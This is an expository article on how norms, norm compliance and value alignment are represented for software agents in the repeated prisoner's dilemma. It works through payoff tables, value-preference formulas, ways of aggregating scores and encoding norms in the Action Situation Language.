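# Representing Norms and Norm Compliance for Agents in Games

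## Basic terms for games, values, norms and compliance

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They choose at the same time and cannot make a binding agreement. Researchers who build software agents (programs that choose their own actions) use this game to try out norms, which are rules about what agents must, may or must not do in given conditions. The game is useful for this because a round has only four possible outcomes, so anyone can list them all and check by hand what a norm changes.

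Call the two agents Alpha and Beta. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, gave the game these payoffs, with Alpha's first in each cell:

| | Beta cooperates | Beta defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| Alpha defects | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Beta cooperates. Alpha then gets 6 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If Beta defects, Alpha gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defection gives Alpha 3 more whatever Beta does, and the same holds for Beta. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Yet if both agents defect, each gets 3, whereas each would get 6 if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the same problem arises whenever the payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, lone cooperation.

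These particular numbers have a further convenience. A player's payoff is 3, minus 3 if it cooperates, plus 6 if the other player cooperates. Write a = 1 if the player cooperates and a = 0 if it defects, and b likewise for the other player:

payoff = 3 − 3a + 6b

A player who cooperates gives up 3 so that the other player receives 6, which raises the joint total by 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trade with this structure. Bill and Rose each own a cap and prefer the other's. If each values their own cap at 3 and the other's at 6, each gets 3 when both keep their caps and 6 when they swap. A player who gives a cap away for nothing gets 0, and one who ends up with both gets 9.

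In the table above, the gain from defecting is always 3, which will make it much easier to work out how large a penalty has to be. In many versions of the dilemma, the gain depends on what the other player does. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms* uses the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, under which defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

The payoffs in the table are also defined to count only what an agent collects, such as points or money, and not anything else it might care about. If they included a concern for fairness, we could not ask separately whether a profitable outcome was also fair.

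### Equilibrium and repeated play

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In a single round a strategy is just an action, so the payoffs in the table are enough to find the equilibria. Under mutual cooperation, either player gains 3 by switching. When only one player defects, the cooperator gains 3 by switching. Under mutual defection, a player who switches loses 3, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

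An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since both players prefer the 6 each they get from mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal, including the two in which the defector gets 9 and the cooperator 0, because every other outcome is worse for the defector. Pareto optimality therefore rules out mutual defection but does not distinguish mutual cooperation from the two lopsided outcomes.

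Play can change when the same two players meet repeatedly. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a dilemma of this kind a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule for choosing an agent's next action based on the history of play. Examples include "always defect" and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

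How much repetition helps cooperation depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, no later round can reward cooperation in it, so both defect. Play in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. John Nash, commenting on the RAND experiment, distinguished this case from a game with a fixed chance of ending after each round. He noted that such a game has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good.

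The payoffs in the table determine how likely another round must be to sustain cooperation. Let p be the chance that play continues after any round. Against such an unforgiving opponent, constant cooperation earns 6 a round, or 6/(1 − p) in expectation. Immediate defection earns 9 and then at most 3 a round, for a best expected total of 9 + 3p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well when p is 1/2 or more, so self-interest alone can then sustain it. But constant defection by both agents is also an equilibrium, and agents cannot tell from the payoffs which of the two patterns to expect. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) reports that economists have studied norms for this reason, and that a norm can coordinate what players expect of each other where several equilibria exist.

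### The world as states and actions

A program that is to apply a norm needs a description of the world the norm applies to. Sierra and colleagues use a labelled transition system, written (S, A, T). S contains every state the world can be in, A the actions open to the agents, and T the transitions, each a triple (s, a, s′) recording that action a leads from state s to state s′. In the repeated dilemma a state is the pair (x, y) of gains that Alpha and Beta have accumulated, and each transition carries the actions the two agents chose in that round. Four transitions leave every state:

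- both cooperate: (x + 6, y + 6)
- only Beta defects: (x, y + 9)
- only Alpha defects: (x + 9, y)
- both defect: (x + 3, y + 3)

A game is then a path through this graph, starting from (0, 0).

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) defines a normative system, the whole set of norms in force, as the set of transitions between states that it forbids. Every state must still have at least one legal transition out of it. Deleting the forbidden transitions gives a model of the world in which everyone obeys the norms.

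However, a state that records only accumulated gains is not always enough to check compliance with a norm. One example is the norm "do not defect against an agent that cooperated in the previous round". Alpha and Beta can reach (9, 9) in two rounds by both cooperating and then both defecting, in which case both break the norm in round two. They can also reach (9, 9) if Alpha alone defects in round one and Beta alone defects in round two. Nobody breaks the norm in this case, because no round precedes round one and Beta's defection follows Alpha's. Checking compliance with such a norm requires either keeping the path or storing the previous actions in the state.

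### Kinds of norm

Norms differ first in where they come from. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, distinguish prescriptive norms, which a designer or central authority sets, from conventions, which spread among the agents themselves until most follow them. "Do not defect" is prescriptive if the designer of the game announces it. If Alpha and Beta come to cooperate steadily because it has worked so far, they have a convention, though an observer might see the same moves in both cases.

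A second difference is whether an agent can break the norm at all. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a railway. One operator puts a barrier in front of the platform that opens only for a valid ticket. Another lets everyone board and sends inspectors through the train. The barrier makes the norm a regimented one, because it removes the forbidden action, while the inspectors make it an enforced one, which passengers can break at some risk of a sanction, a cost for breaking it. (A determined passenger can climb a real barrier. In a software game the designer can delete "defect" from the list of moves, and no agent will climb over that.)

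Researchers disagree about whether a regimented norm is a norm at all. Bench-Capon reports the argument that it is more like a rule of chess, since the agent can only comply or not play. Montes and Sierra instead treat regimentation as the extreme case of enforcement, in which the authority detects every violation. One reason to distinguish regimentation from perfect detection is that, in the payoff table, an agent certain to be fined 2 for defecting still ends up 1 better off than if it had cooperated, so perfect detection need not prevent defection. The distinction also matters in practice because every agent complies with a regimented norm by construction, so a perfect record is no evidence of how an agent would act if it had the choice.

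Some norms are prohibitions, which rule out an action, and others are obligations, which require one. Andrighetto and colleagues point out that prohibitions are easier to regiment, because a designer can block a prohibited action but would have to force an autonomous agent to perform an obligatory one. In the basic dilemma, prohibiting defection has the same effect as obliging cooperation, because each agent has only two moves. The two norms differ in the optional version of the game, where either player may decline to play and both then receive a payoff between 3 and 6. An agent prohibited from defecting may still cooperate or decline, whereas an agent obliged to cooperate may not decline either. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, observe that obligations and prohibitions can take the form of constraints on behaviour, but that permissions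 do not seem to.

### From social laws to normative multi-agent systems

The study of norms for software agents grew out of a robot traffic problem. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz addressed it first in a 1992 conference paper, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, and more fully in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for all of them, and robots that had to negotiate every near-collision might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, such as "keep to the right of the path", that every programmer would obey and could expect the others to obey. Formally, a social law is a set of constraints, each pairing an action with the condition under which the law prohibits it.

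A law can easily restrict agents too much. Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law sends every robot along one snaking circuit through all the cells of an n × n grid. No robots collide, but a trip to a nearby cell can take on the order of n² steps, and the programmers have nothing left to decide. Their second law, for robots that can sense others one cell away, sets up one-way lanes with first-come, first-served junctions, which let robots follow nearly optimal paths. A useful law guarantees each agent a workable plan between any two states that matter. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding one is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

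All of this work assumed that agents obey the norms. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. Ågotnes and colleagues then treated compliance as a move in a game. In their example, two agents want one resource, and a norm forbids each to hold on to it. If both comply, each moves two steps up its ranked list of goals. If only one complies, it gains nothing and the other moves up three steps. If neither complies, nothing changes. The choice of whether to comply is therefore very nearly another prisoner's dilemma, because both agents would benefit if both followed the norm, but each does at least as well by ignoring it, whatever the other does.

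Logicians had been working on the same problem in a different way. Boella and colleagues quote Meyer and Wieringa's 1993 complaint that system specifications usually ruled out illegal behaviour and so could not state what should happen when it occurred anyway. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, offered a way to state this. The two lines of work came together in the study of normative multi-agent systems, in which explicitly stated norms govern how a group of agents behaves.

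The first workshop on normative multiagent systems took place in England in April 2005. The organisers, Boella and colleagues, defined such systems in a way that allows for violation, since agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms. A second workshop in 2007 shifted the emphasis. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, describe a move from norms imposed by an authority towards norms that agents create, communicate and enforce among themselves, and they place the early social laws at the lowest of five levels of development. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, still use this vocabulary for language models that compete in a repeated market game.

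### Three questions about one round

Suppose now that the designer lays down the norm "do not defect" for both agents and leaves them able to break it. Suppose also that the designer cares about equality. Equality is a value, a standard by which states of the world are judged better or worse, and the gap between the two agents' gains will serve as a rough measure of it. One round from (0, 0) can go four ways:

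| Alpha, Beta | Payoffs | Who complied | Gap | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 | both | 0 | 12 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 9 | Alpha | 9 | 9 |
| defect, cooperate | 9, 0 | Beta | 9 | 9 |
| defect, defect | 3, 3 | neither | 0 | 6 |

An agent complies with a norm when it acts as the norm requires in situations where the norm applies. Compliance depends only on the norm and the agent's actions. In the second row, Alpha complied and Beta did not. Complying earned Alpha nothing and helped to produce one of the two most unequal results available, but these outcomes do not affect whether Alpha complied.

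Whether a round served a value depends instead on its outcome. In the last row both agents broke the norm, yet their payoffs were as equal as under mutual cooperation. If the designer had cared about the joint total, the same round would have been the worst of the four. Montes and Sierra therefore hold that whether a norm supports a value must be determined from the outcomes it brings about, and they contrast this with earlier work in which the designer states in advance which values each norm supports. "Do not defect" seems to support equality, but a designer who stated this in advance could miss that the payoffs differ by 9 when only one agent complies, as in the second row.

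In the third row, Alpha defected and earned 9, which is more than Beta's 0 and more than the 6 Alpha would have earned by cooperating. In the last row, whether Alpha earned more depends on the comparison. Its 3 is more than the 0 it would have earned by cooperating against a defector, equal to Beta's 3, and half the 6 it would have earned if both agents had complied. Anyone who claims that defection earns an agent more therefore needs to specify which comparison they mean.

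## Writing a value as a preference over outcomes

The gap between two agents' gains is only a rough measure of equality. A gap of 9 is as bad as it can be when the agents hold 9 and 0, but it hardly matters when they hold 909 and 900. A designer who also cares about personal gain needs a common scale to weigh it against the gap. Sierra and colleagues therefore write a value as a function that compares two states of the world and returns a number from −1 to 1.

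The function, Prf, takes four inputs: a state s, a later state s′, an agent and a value. It returns a number, called the value-based preference, which is positive if the agent prefers s′ to s in light of that value, negative if it prefers s, and 0 if it is indifferent. The agent is an input because two agents who value equality may understand it differently, and the value is an input because one agent may find the same change good for its own gain but bad for equality. The action is not an input, so different actions that lead from s to s′ must receive the same number.

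Most facts about a state have no bearing on a given value. Sierra and colleagues suggest that if an agent values equality between men and women, its preferences should depend on whether men and women receive the same salaries, but not on whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. Which facts matter also depends on the setting. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes (2023) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating a value as an abstract idea that becomes concrete only as a goal in a particular situation. Equality might mean redistributing wealth through taxes, or splitting the chores evenly at home. In the repeated dilemma, a formula for equality can use only the accumulated gains x and y.

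### Six formulas

Sierra and colleagues offer four formulas for equality, because people mean different things by the word. Each gives Alpha's preference for moving from (x, y) to (x′, y′). The first two use the relative gap, which is the difference between the agents' holdings divided by the larger holding. It is 0 when the agents hold the same amount and 1 when one of them has nothing. The names are only for convenience, and the numbers are those in the original paper.

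- Gap reduction (7): |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)
- Equal growth (8): (1 − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)) × (x′ − x) / max(x, x′)
- Relative growth (9): (x′ − x) / (2 max(x, x′)) − (y′ − y) / (2 max(y, y′))
- Own growth (10): (x′ − x) / max(x, x′)

Sierra and colleagues first presented this model at a workshop in 2019. A year later, Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, introduced two new formulas that they considered less sensitive to the exact payoffs. For equality they use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality in income or wealth. With two agents the index is |x − y| / (2(x + y)), which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1/2 when one agent has everything. Montes and Sierra stretch this range so that perfect equality scores 1 and perfect inequality −1:

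Gini equality = 1 − 2|x′ − y′| / (x′ + y′)

The companion formula for personal gain depends only on what the agent earned in the round. A payoff of 0 scores −1, 3 scores −1/3, 6 scores 1/3 and 9 scores 1.

Suppose Alpha and Beta both cooperated in the first round and now stand at (6, 6). Alpha's preferences for the four possible second rounds are as follows:

| | Both cooperate: 12, 12 | Only Beta defects: 6, 15 | Only Alpha defects: 15, 6 | Both defect: 9, 9 |
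|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap reduction | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Equal growth | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Relative growth | 0 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Own growth | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Gini equality | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Personal gain | 0.33 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |

The five equality formulas do not all rank the same round first. Gap reduction and Gini equality give the two equal outcomes the same top score. Equal growth ranks mutual cooperation first. Relative growth and own growth both rank Alpha's lone defection first, even though it opens a gap where there was none. This is intended for own growth, which Sierra and colleagues describe as a preference for personal gain regardless of equality. However, they describe relative growth as a preference for personal gain "only if equality is not lower", and the formula does not enforce that condition. It compares how fast the two holdings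 grew, and gives Alpha 0.30 for a round that raised the relative gap from 0 to 0.6. Working through a few rounds by hand would help anyone writing such a formula check that it matches its description.

Gap reduction and Gini equality rank the four rounds in the same order, but gap reduction gives mutual cooperation 0 and Gini equality gives it 1. Gap reduction measures the change in equality during the round, and two agents who were already equal can't become more so. Gini equality measures how equal they are afterwards. Montes and Sierra chose Gini equality because the game starts from perfect equality, so watching for disparities is more useful than comparing consecutive states. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the model for a self-driving car, with an example that also scores change. The norm "always drive slow" keeps the car safe at every step and scores 0 for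 safety, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but the 0 means that safety did not change and doesn't imply that the car was only moderately safe.

The first round needs a separate rule because at (0, 0) the relative gap is 0/0, and so is the growth of an agent that starts with nothing and earns nothing. Sierra and colleagues do not state one. The natural choice is to count 0/0 as 0, since two agents with equal holdings have no gap and an agent that earns nothing has not grown. Even then, Alpha's own growth in the first round is 1 whether it earns 3, 6 or 9, because the formula divides the gain by the new holding, and the two are equal when Alpha starts with nothing. Gini equality avoids division by zero after the first round because the two agents together always hold at least 6 by then.

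### From one round to many

A norm affects many rounds, so Sierra and colleagues average the preferences. They take every path the game can follow under the norm, add up the agent's preferences for all the transitions on those paths, and divide by the number of transitions:

value alignment score = (sum of Prf over all transitions on all paths) / (total number of transitions)

A positive score means that the norm tends to move the world towards states the agent prefers, given the value. The difference between two norms' scores shows how they compare.

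Each round can go four ways, so the number of paths grows quickly. A ten-round game has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, paths. Sierra and colleagues therefore propose drawing m paths of length l at random and dividing the sum of their preferences by m × l. They drew 20,000 paths of ten rounds each, and Montes and Sierra drew 10,000.

Both versions of the score give every transition equal weight. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since agents do not choose all their actions equally often, and suggest using probabilities where these are known. Montes and Sierra (2020) specify how each agent plays and score the resulting paths, so the same average measures a pair of strategies instead of a norm.

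Barez and Torr average first within each path and then across paths. This gives the same result as Sierra and colleagues' average if all paths have the same length, but the two can differ otherwise. If one path has a single transition with preference 1 and another has three transitions with preference 0, Sierra and colleagues' average is 1/4 and Barez and Torr's is 1/2. In a game with a fixed chance of ending after each round, Barez and Torr's version therefore gives each round of a short game more weight than each round of a long one.

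In 2022, Montes and Sierra made a larger change by proposing a score that depends only on the last state of each path. Suppose Alpha alone defects in round one and Beta alone defects in round two, so the game goes from (9, 0) to (9, 9). Gini equality is −1 after the first round and 1 after the second, so the average is 0. The last state alone scores 1, the same as if both agents had cooperated throughout. The choice between averaging and using only the last state therefore depends on whether temporary inequality matters. Montes and Sierra mention averaging over all the states visited, or taking the worst of them, as alternatives.

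### Three properties of the formulas

Gap reduction also depends only on the last state, although its formula does not make this obvious. Write g₀ for the relative gap at the start, g₁ for the gap after one round, and so on. The preferences for three rounds add up to

(g₀ − g₁) + (g₁ − g₂) + (g₂ − g₃) = g₀ − g₃

Each gap in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The game starts with g₀ = 0, so over l rounds

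score = −(final relative gap) / l

The score can therefore never be above 0. In a game of ten rounds it lies between −0.1 and 0. If Alpha cooperates and Beta defects in all ten rounds, they end at (0, 90), the most unequal outcome possible, yet the score is only −0.1. After a hundred such rounds it would be −0.01. A designer can still compare norms using scores from games of the same length, but not from games of different lengths. The path through (9, 0) to (9, 9) scores 0, the same as constant cooperation.

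A second property is that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the scores from any of Sierra and colleagues' four formulas. Each formula divides one amount of gain by another, so the factor cancels. The scores are therefore the same whether the game pays in cents or euros. They are also the same after a tax of one third on every payoff, which matters for the ranking of tax norms. Gini equality has the same property.

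Adding a constant to the payoffs changes the equality scores, even though game theorists would treat the two payoff tables as equivalent. Suppose each agent receives 3 extra points every round. Defecting still earns 3 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so the equilibria stay the same. But a lone defection in round one now leads to (12, 3) instead of (9, 0), and the relative gap falls from 1 to 0.75.

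Measuring gaps as ratios also makes an early inequality count for less over time. If Alpha defects alone in the first round and both agents cooperate from then on, Alpha stays 9 points ahead. Gini equality still rises from −1 to 0.14, 0.45 and 0.60 over the next three rounds, because 9 points become a smaller share of the agents' total. This seems right if the points are money that both agents keep earning, but less so if Beta is still owed compensation.

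The third property is that personal gain is simply the payoff on a different scale:

personal gain = 2 × payoff / 9 − 1

The score over a path is therefore 2/9 of the average payoff per round, minus 1. Constant mutual cooperation scores 1/3, and constant mutual defection scores −1/3. A strategy that maximises this score also maximises the agent's total points. The earlier payoff formula, 3 − 3a + 6b, becomes −1/3 − 2a/3 + 4b/3 on this scale.

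This works only because the payoffs 0, 3, 6 and 9 are evenly spaced. Montes and Sierra rank the payoffs and assign them evenly spaced scores, however far apart the payoffs are. With the more common payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, an agent that receives 5 once and 0 three times collects 5 points, compared with 4 points from four rounds of mutual defection. But its average score would be −0.50, compared with −0.33 for mutual defection. In that game, maximising the score and maximising points can require different actions.

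### Combining values and agents

Each score so far is for one agent and one value. A designer who wants a single number for a group with several values can first combine each agent's preferences across values and then combine the results across agents, or combine across agents first. Sierra and colleagues note that both orders give the same result if each step takes the plain average, just as adding up a table by rows or by columns gives the same total. With other functions, the order can change the result.

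In the earlier (6, 6) example, suppose Alpha defects alone. Gini equality is then 0.14 for both agents, and personal gain is 1 for Alpha and −1 for Beta. Suppose also that we take the worse result across values, on the view that success on one value should not excuse failure on another, and the average across agents. If we combine values first, Alpha's worse result is 0.14 and Beta's is −1, for an average of −0.43. If we combine agents first, equality averages 0.14 and personal gain averages 0, so the worse result is 0. The round therefore counts as clearly bad if we combine values first but neutral if we combine agents first. The results differ because averaging the gains first lets Alpha's 9 make up for Beta's 0 before we take the worse result.

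Averaging over paths also combines results, and Montes and Sierra point out that the order of averaging and taking the worst result among agents can affect the answer. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which agent defects alone in a one-round game. The worse-off agent's personal gain is −1 either way, so taking the worst result first and then averaging gives −1. Each agent's personal gain averages 0 over the two possibilities, so averaging first and then taking the worst result gives 0. The designer has to decide whether an equal chance of being worse off makes the result fair.

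Economists who measure inequality across several aspects of life face a similar choice. *Evolution of global inequality in well-being* (2024) first combines three dimensions of well-being for each person and then measures inequality between people. One parameter controls how far the dimensions complement each other, and another controls how strongly the index penalises inequality. Economists can calculate the index from each dimension separately only when the two parameters are equal. Otherwise, they also need to know whether the same people do badly on all three.

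Even a plain average of the agents' preferences can lose important information. Under relative growth, Beta's preference is always the negative of Alpha's, so their average is 0 whatever they do.

Weighted sums raise a different problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for travel time and −2.0 for fuel, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If time counts double, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, even though it is worse on time, the value with more weight. The result also depends on the units. If time is measured in units half as long, its scores double to −3.6 and −4.2. The totals become −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver takes the city route with the same weights.

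Keeping every preference between −1 and 1 does not solve this. Suppose Alpha gives equality and personal gain equal weight over ten rounds and compares exploiting a constant cooperator with mutual cooperation. Exploitation scores 1 for personal gain, and cooperation scores 1/3. If Alpha measures equality by gap reduction, the equality scores are −0.1 for exploitation and 0 for cooperation, so exploitation has the higher total, 0.45 to 0.17. If Alpha uses Gini equality, the equality scores are −1 and 1, and cooperation has the higher total, 0.67 to 0. Gap reduction can reach −1 in a single round, but its average over ten rounds covers such a narrow range that it barely affects the total.

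In 2022, Montes and Sierra tried a stricter way to combine two values, multiplying their scores. They reverse the sign when both scores are negative, since two negative scores would otherwise give a positive product. The product is high only if both scores are high. But when only one score is negative, raising the other makes the result worse. If one score stays at −1, for example, raising the other from 0.1 to 1 lowers the product from −0.1 to −1.

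### Outcomes or stated links

All of these scores require a model of the game and of how the agents play it. The alternative is to state directly which norms promote which values. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) takes as given a number from −1 to 1 for each norm and value. In its example of an airport border, a norm that lets all passengers cross freely gets 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and a norm that requires them to register their passports gets the opposite scores.

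A later paper works them out from judgements about actions. In Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, the designer says how praiseworthy it is, in the light of a value, to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Both numbers run from −1 to 1, and they may not both be positive or both negative. An obligation to perform the action then promotes the value by

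(praise for performing − praise for skipping) / 2

A prohibition gets the obligation's number with the opposite sign, and a permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number. In one example, agents find rubbish in their path. For civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clean scores 0.4. For timeliness, cleaning scores −0.5 and leaving it scores 0.5, so the obligation scores −0.5. If civility counts twice as much as timeliness, the obligation's total score is 0.3.

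A designer who considers defection as bad for equality as an action can be would assign −1 to defecting and 1 to not defecting. The norm "do not defect" then promotes equality by 1, regardless of who obeys it. But Gini equality after the first round is 1 if both agents comply and −1 if only one does. This difference is the best reason to judge norms by outcomes whenever compliance is in doubt.

But Gini equality is also 1 if neither agent complies. Some people think it is wrong to betray a partner who cooperates, whatever points each agent gets, and no measure of equality will reflect that. Adding the joint total as a second value would rank mutual defection lower, but only because it produces fewer points. A judgement about the action expresses the objection to betrayal directly.

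Stated links are also easier to obtain where outcomes are hard to simulate. Serramia and colleagues take some of their judgements from the European Values Study, a large survey. On their scale from −1 to 1, Swedish respondents who considered religion important gave adoption by homosexual couples 0.44, and their Albanian counterparts gave it −0.64. Nobody has a model of society from which they could derive such numbers using the consequences of adoption law. The survey also shows that people can name the same value and draw opposite conclusions from it, much as the formulas for equality give opposite results.

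The two approaches are more alike than their labels suggest. Montes and Sierra describe the 2018 method as implicitly deontological, meaning that it ties values to norms themselves and not to their results. Yet in 2023 Serramia and colleagues called their own approach "inherently utilitarian", because it adds up degrees of promotion across values. Both approaches also depend on a designer's judgement, which is about norms or actions when the links to values are stated directly, and about which states are better, and by how much, when values are defined over outcomes. An outcome formula is easier to check, because anyone with the payoff table can calculate what it implies and find a mistake like the one in relative growth. No comparable calculation can test a stated score, such as the 1 for safety given to passport registration.

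An agent can use both norms and values. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026), an agent chooses the action with the best value among those its norms allow. It can also decide how far to endorse a norm by checking the outcomes the norm obliges, permits or prohibits against a minimum for each value. Such an agent could refuse to betray a partner and still object to a norm that leaves one side with nothing.

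Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that judging by outcomes is by far the most common approach among researchers who build agents that reason about values. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024), for example, describes agents that act to bring about states that fit their values better. There is less evidence that the formulas capture what people mean by a value, and Barez and Torr say their version of the model still needs empirical testing.

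Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose learning the formula from examples instead of writing it by hand. Experts compare pairs of outcomes by one value, such as sustainability, and an algorithm fits a function that reproduces their comparisons. A second step infers from an agent's choices how much weight it gives each value. The method assumes that everyone involved understands each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take to some people and an equal division of work to others, and a single function fitted to both groups' answers might represent neither.

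## Writing a norm into the rules of the game

Once a designer has decided which outcomes are better, they can write a norm that steers agents towards them. The designer can either regiment the norm by deleting "defect" from the agents' available actions, or enforce it by leaving "defect" available and changing the consequences, for example by attaching a fine.

### The parts of a norm

People usually state norms in ordinary sentences, which can leave out things a program needs to know. The political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), offered a way to take such sentences apart. Their grammar has five parts, and the norm "neither player may defect in any round, or else it pays a fine of 7" contains all of them:

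- the attributes, or whom the statement applies to: both players
- the deontic, or whether they must, may or must not: must not
- the aim, or the action or outcome in question: defecting
- the conditions, or when the statement applies: in every round
- the "or else", or what happens to a player who does not comply: a fine of 7

Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five parts a rule, one without the "or else" a norm, and one that also lacks the deontic a shared strategy, such as "players cooperate in every round". Researchers who build agents tend to call a statement a norm whether or not it includes a sanction.

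The grammar is a useful checklist for finding what a norm leaves out. For example, "Do not defect" does not specify what happens to defectors. But the grammar has no separate component for the chance of catching a violator, which matters as much as the size of the fine.

Pieper, Virgüez and colleagues report in *The Use of the Institutional Grammar 1.0 for Institutional Analysis* that researchers have since used the grammar to study the institutions described in single documents and to compare institutions across countries and periods. Turning a statement into a game is a different task, and Crawford and Ostrom did not design the grammar for machines to read.

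### The Action Situation Language

Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) built the Action Situation Language for this purpose in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*. The language draws on Elinor Ostrom's theory that three things shape any social interaction: the physical surroundings, the people involved and the rules. A description in the language has a separate file for each. Rules are the easiest of the three to change in the short term, so a user can add or remove them without changing anything else. The software is AI4Europe's open-source library *ngames*.

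The language has four types of rule:

- Boundary rules determine which agents take part.
- Position rules give participants their roles, such as "prisoner" or "voter".
- Choice rules give each role its actions.
- Control rules determine what effects the actions have.

A norm that removes an action is therefore a choice rule, and a norm that attaches a sanction is a control rule. But many rules in this language are not norms. For example, one control rule in the prisoner's dilemma gives two cooperators a payoff of 6 each, but doesn't require anyone to do anything. Montes and colleagues use "rule" for laws of nature as well as human regulations.

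Every rule has the form "if … then … where …" and a whole-number priority. Rules that describe the unregulated game have priority 0, and regulations have priority 1 or more. When two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority overrides the other. A rule can also cancel a consequence of a lower-priority rule by including that consequence with the symbol `~` in front.

### The repeated dilemma in code

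Montes and colleagues' first example is a three-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 9, 6, 3 and 0. With the players renamed Alpha and Beta, the first file contains only `agent(alpha).` and `agent(beta).`

The second file describes the state of the game. Each player starts with a total of 0, written `initially(payoff(P,0))`, and the game ends when `rounds(N)` reaches 3. The file also states that no player can have two different totals at once, a rule the program uses to update the state. After each round, the program keeps every old fact that does not contradict a new one. Alpha's new total contradicts the old one and so replaces it. In the Game Description Language, an older language for programs that play many different games, the rules have to derive every fact that stays true as well as every fact that changes.

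The third file contains eight rules. A boundary rule admits both agents, and a position rule makes them prisoners. Two choice rules let a prisoner cooperate or defect, for example `if role(P,prisoner) then can(P,defect)`. One control rule counts the rounds, and three more set the players' payoffs. Three are enough for the four outcomes because one rule covers both outcomes in which only one player defects.

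To regiment the norm "do not defect", the designer adds a choice rule with priority 1 and the consequence `~can(P,defect)`. An obligation works the same way, except that the rule removes every action other than the obligatory one.

The language can also express a permission. If a rule with priority 1 removes "defect", a rule with priority 2 and the consequence `can(P,defect)` restores it. Boella and colleagues observed that permissions do not seem to constrain behaviour. Here a permission is an exception to a prohibition, and has no effect unless a lower-priority rule has removed the action.

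### From rules to a game tree

A program called the interpreter works out which rules apply in a given state. Suppose a rule with priority 1 prohibits a third defection in a row, and Alpha has just defected twice. The interpreter finds three choice rules that apply to Alpha and sorts them by priority, with `~can(alpha,defect)` at the top. It then goes down the list, accepts `can(alpha,cooperate)` and skips `can(alpha,defect)` because the higher-priority rule has cancelled it, so Alpha can only cooperate.

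The interpreter also starts with the highest-priority control rules, but it ignores a whole rule if any of its consequences contradicts something already established. If two contradictory rules have the same priority, the result can depend on their order in the file, so the author has to avoid such pairs.

A second program, the game engine, uses these results to build a tree of every way the game can go:

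1. It applies the boundary and position rules once and sets the starting facts.
2. It finds each player's actions from the choice rules and adds a layer of branches for each player. Alpha's branches come first, but the tree marks Beta's positions as ones that Beta cannot tell apart, so the two players in effect move at the same time.
3. For each combination of actions, it applies the control rules to find the next state. If chance plays a part, it adds a branch for each possible result, with its probability.
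4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from each new state until the game ends or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Each round of the dilemma adds two nodes for Alpha's move and four for Beta's to each branch of the tree. The three-round tree therefore has 1 + 6 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 127 nodes, including 64 endings. The user can have the engine ignore all rules above a chosen priority, so the same files can produce the game with or without a norm.

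After the engine has run, the user sets how much each ending is worth to a player, using points or something else, such as a measure of equality. In the 2023 thesis, Montes uses the language to find which outcomes a norm leads to, then scores those outcomes by the values they serve.

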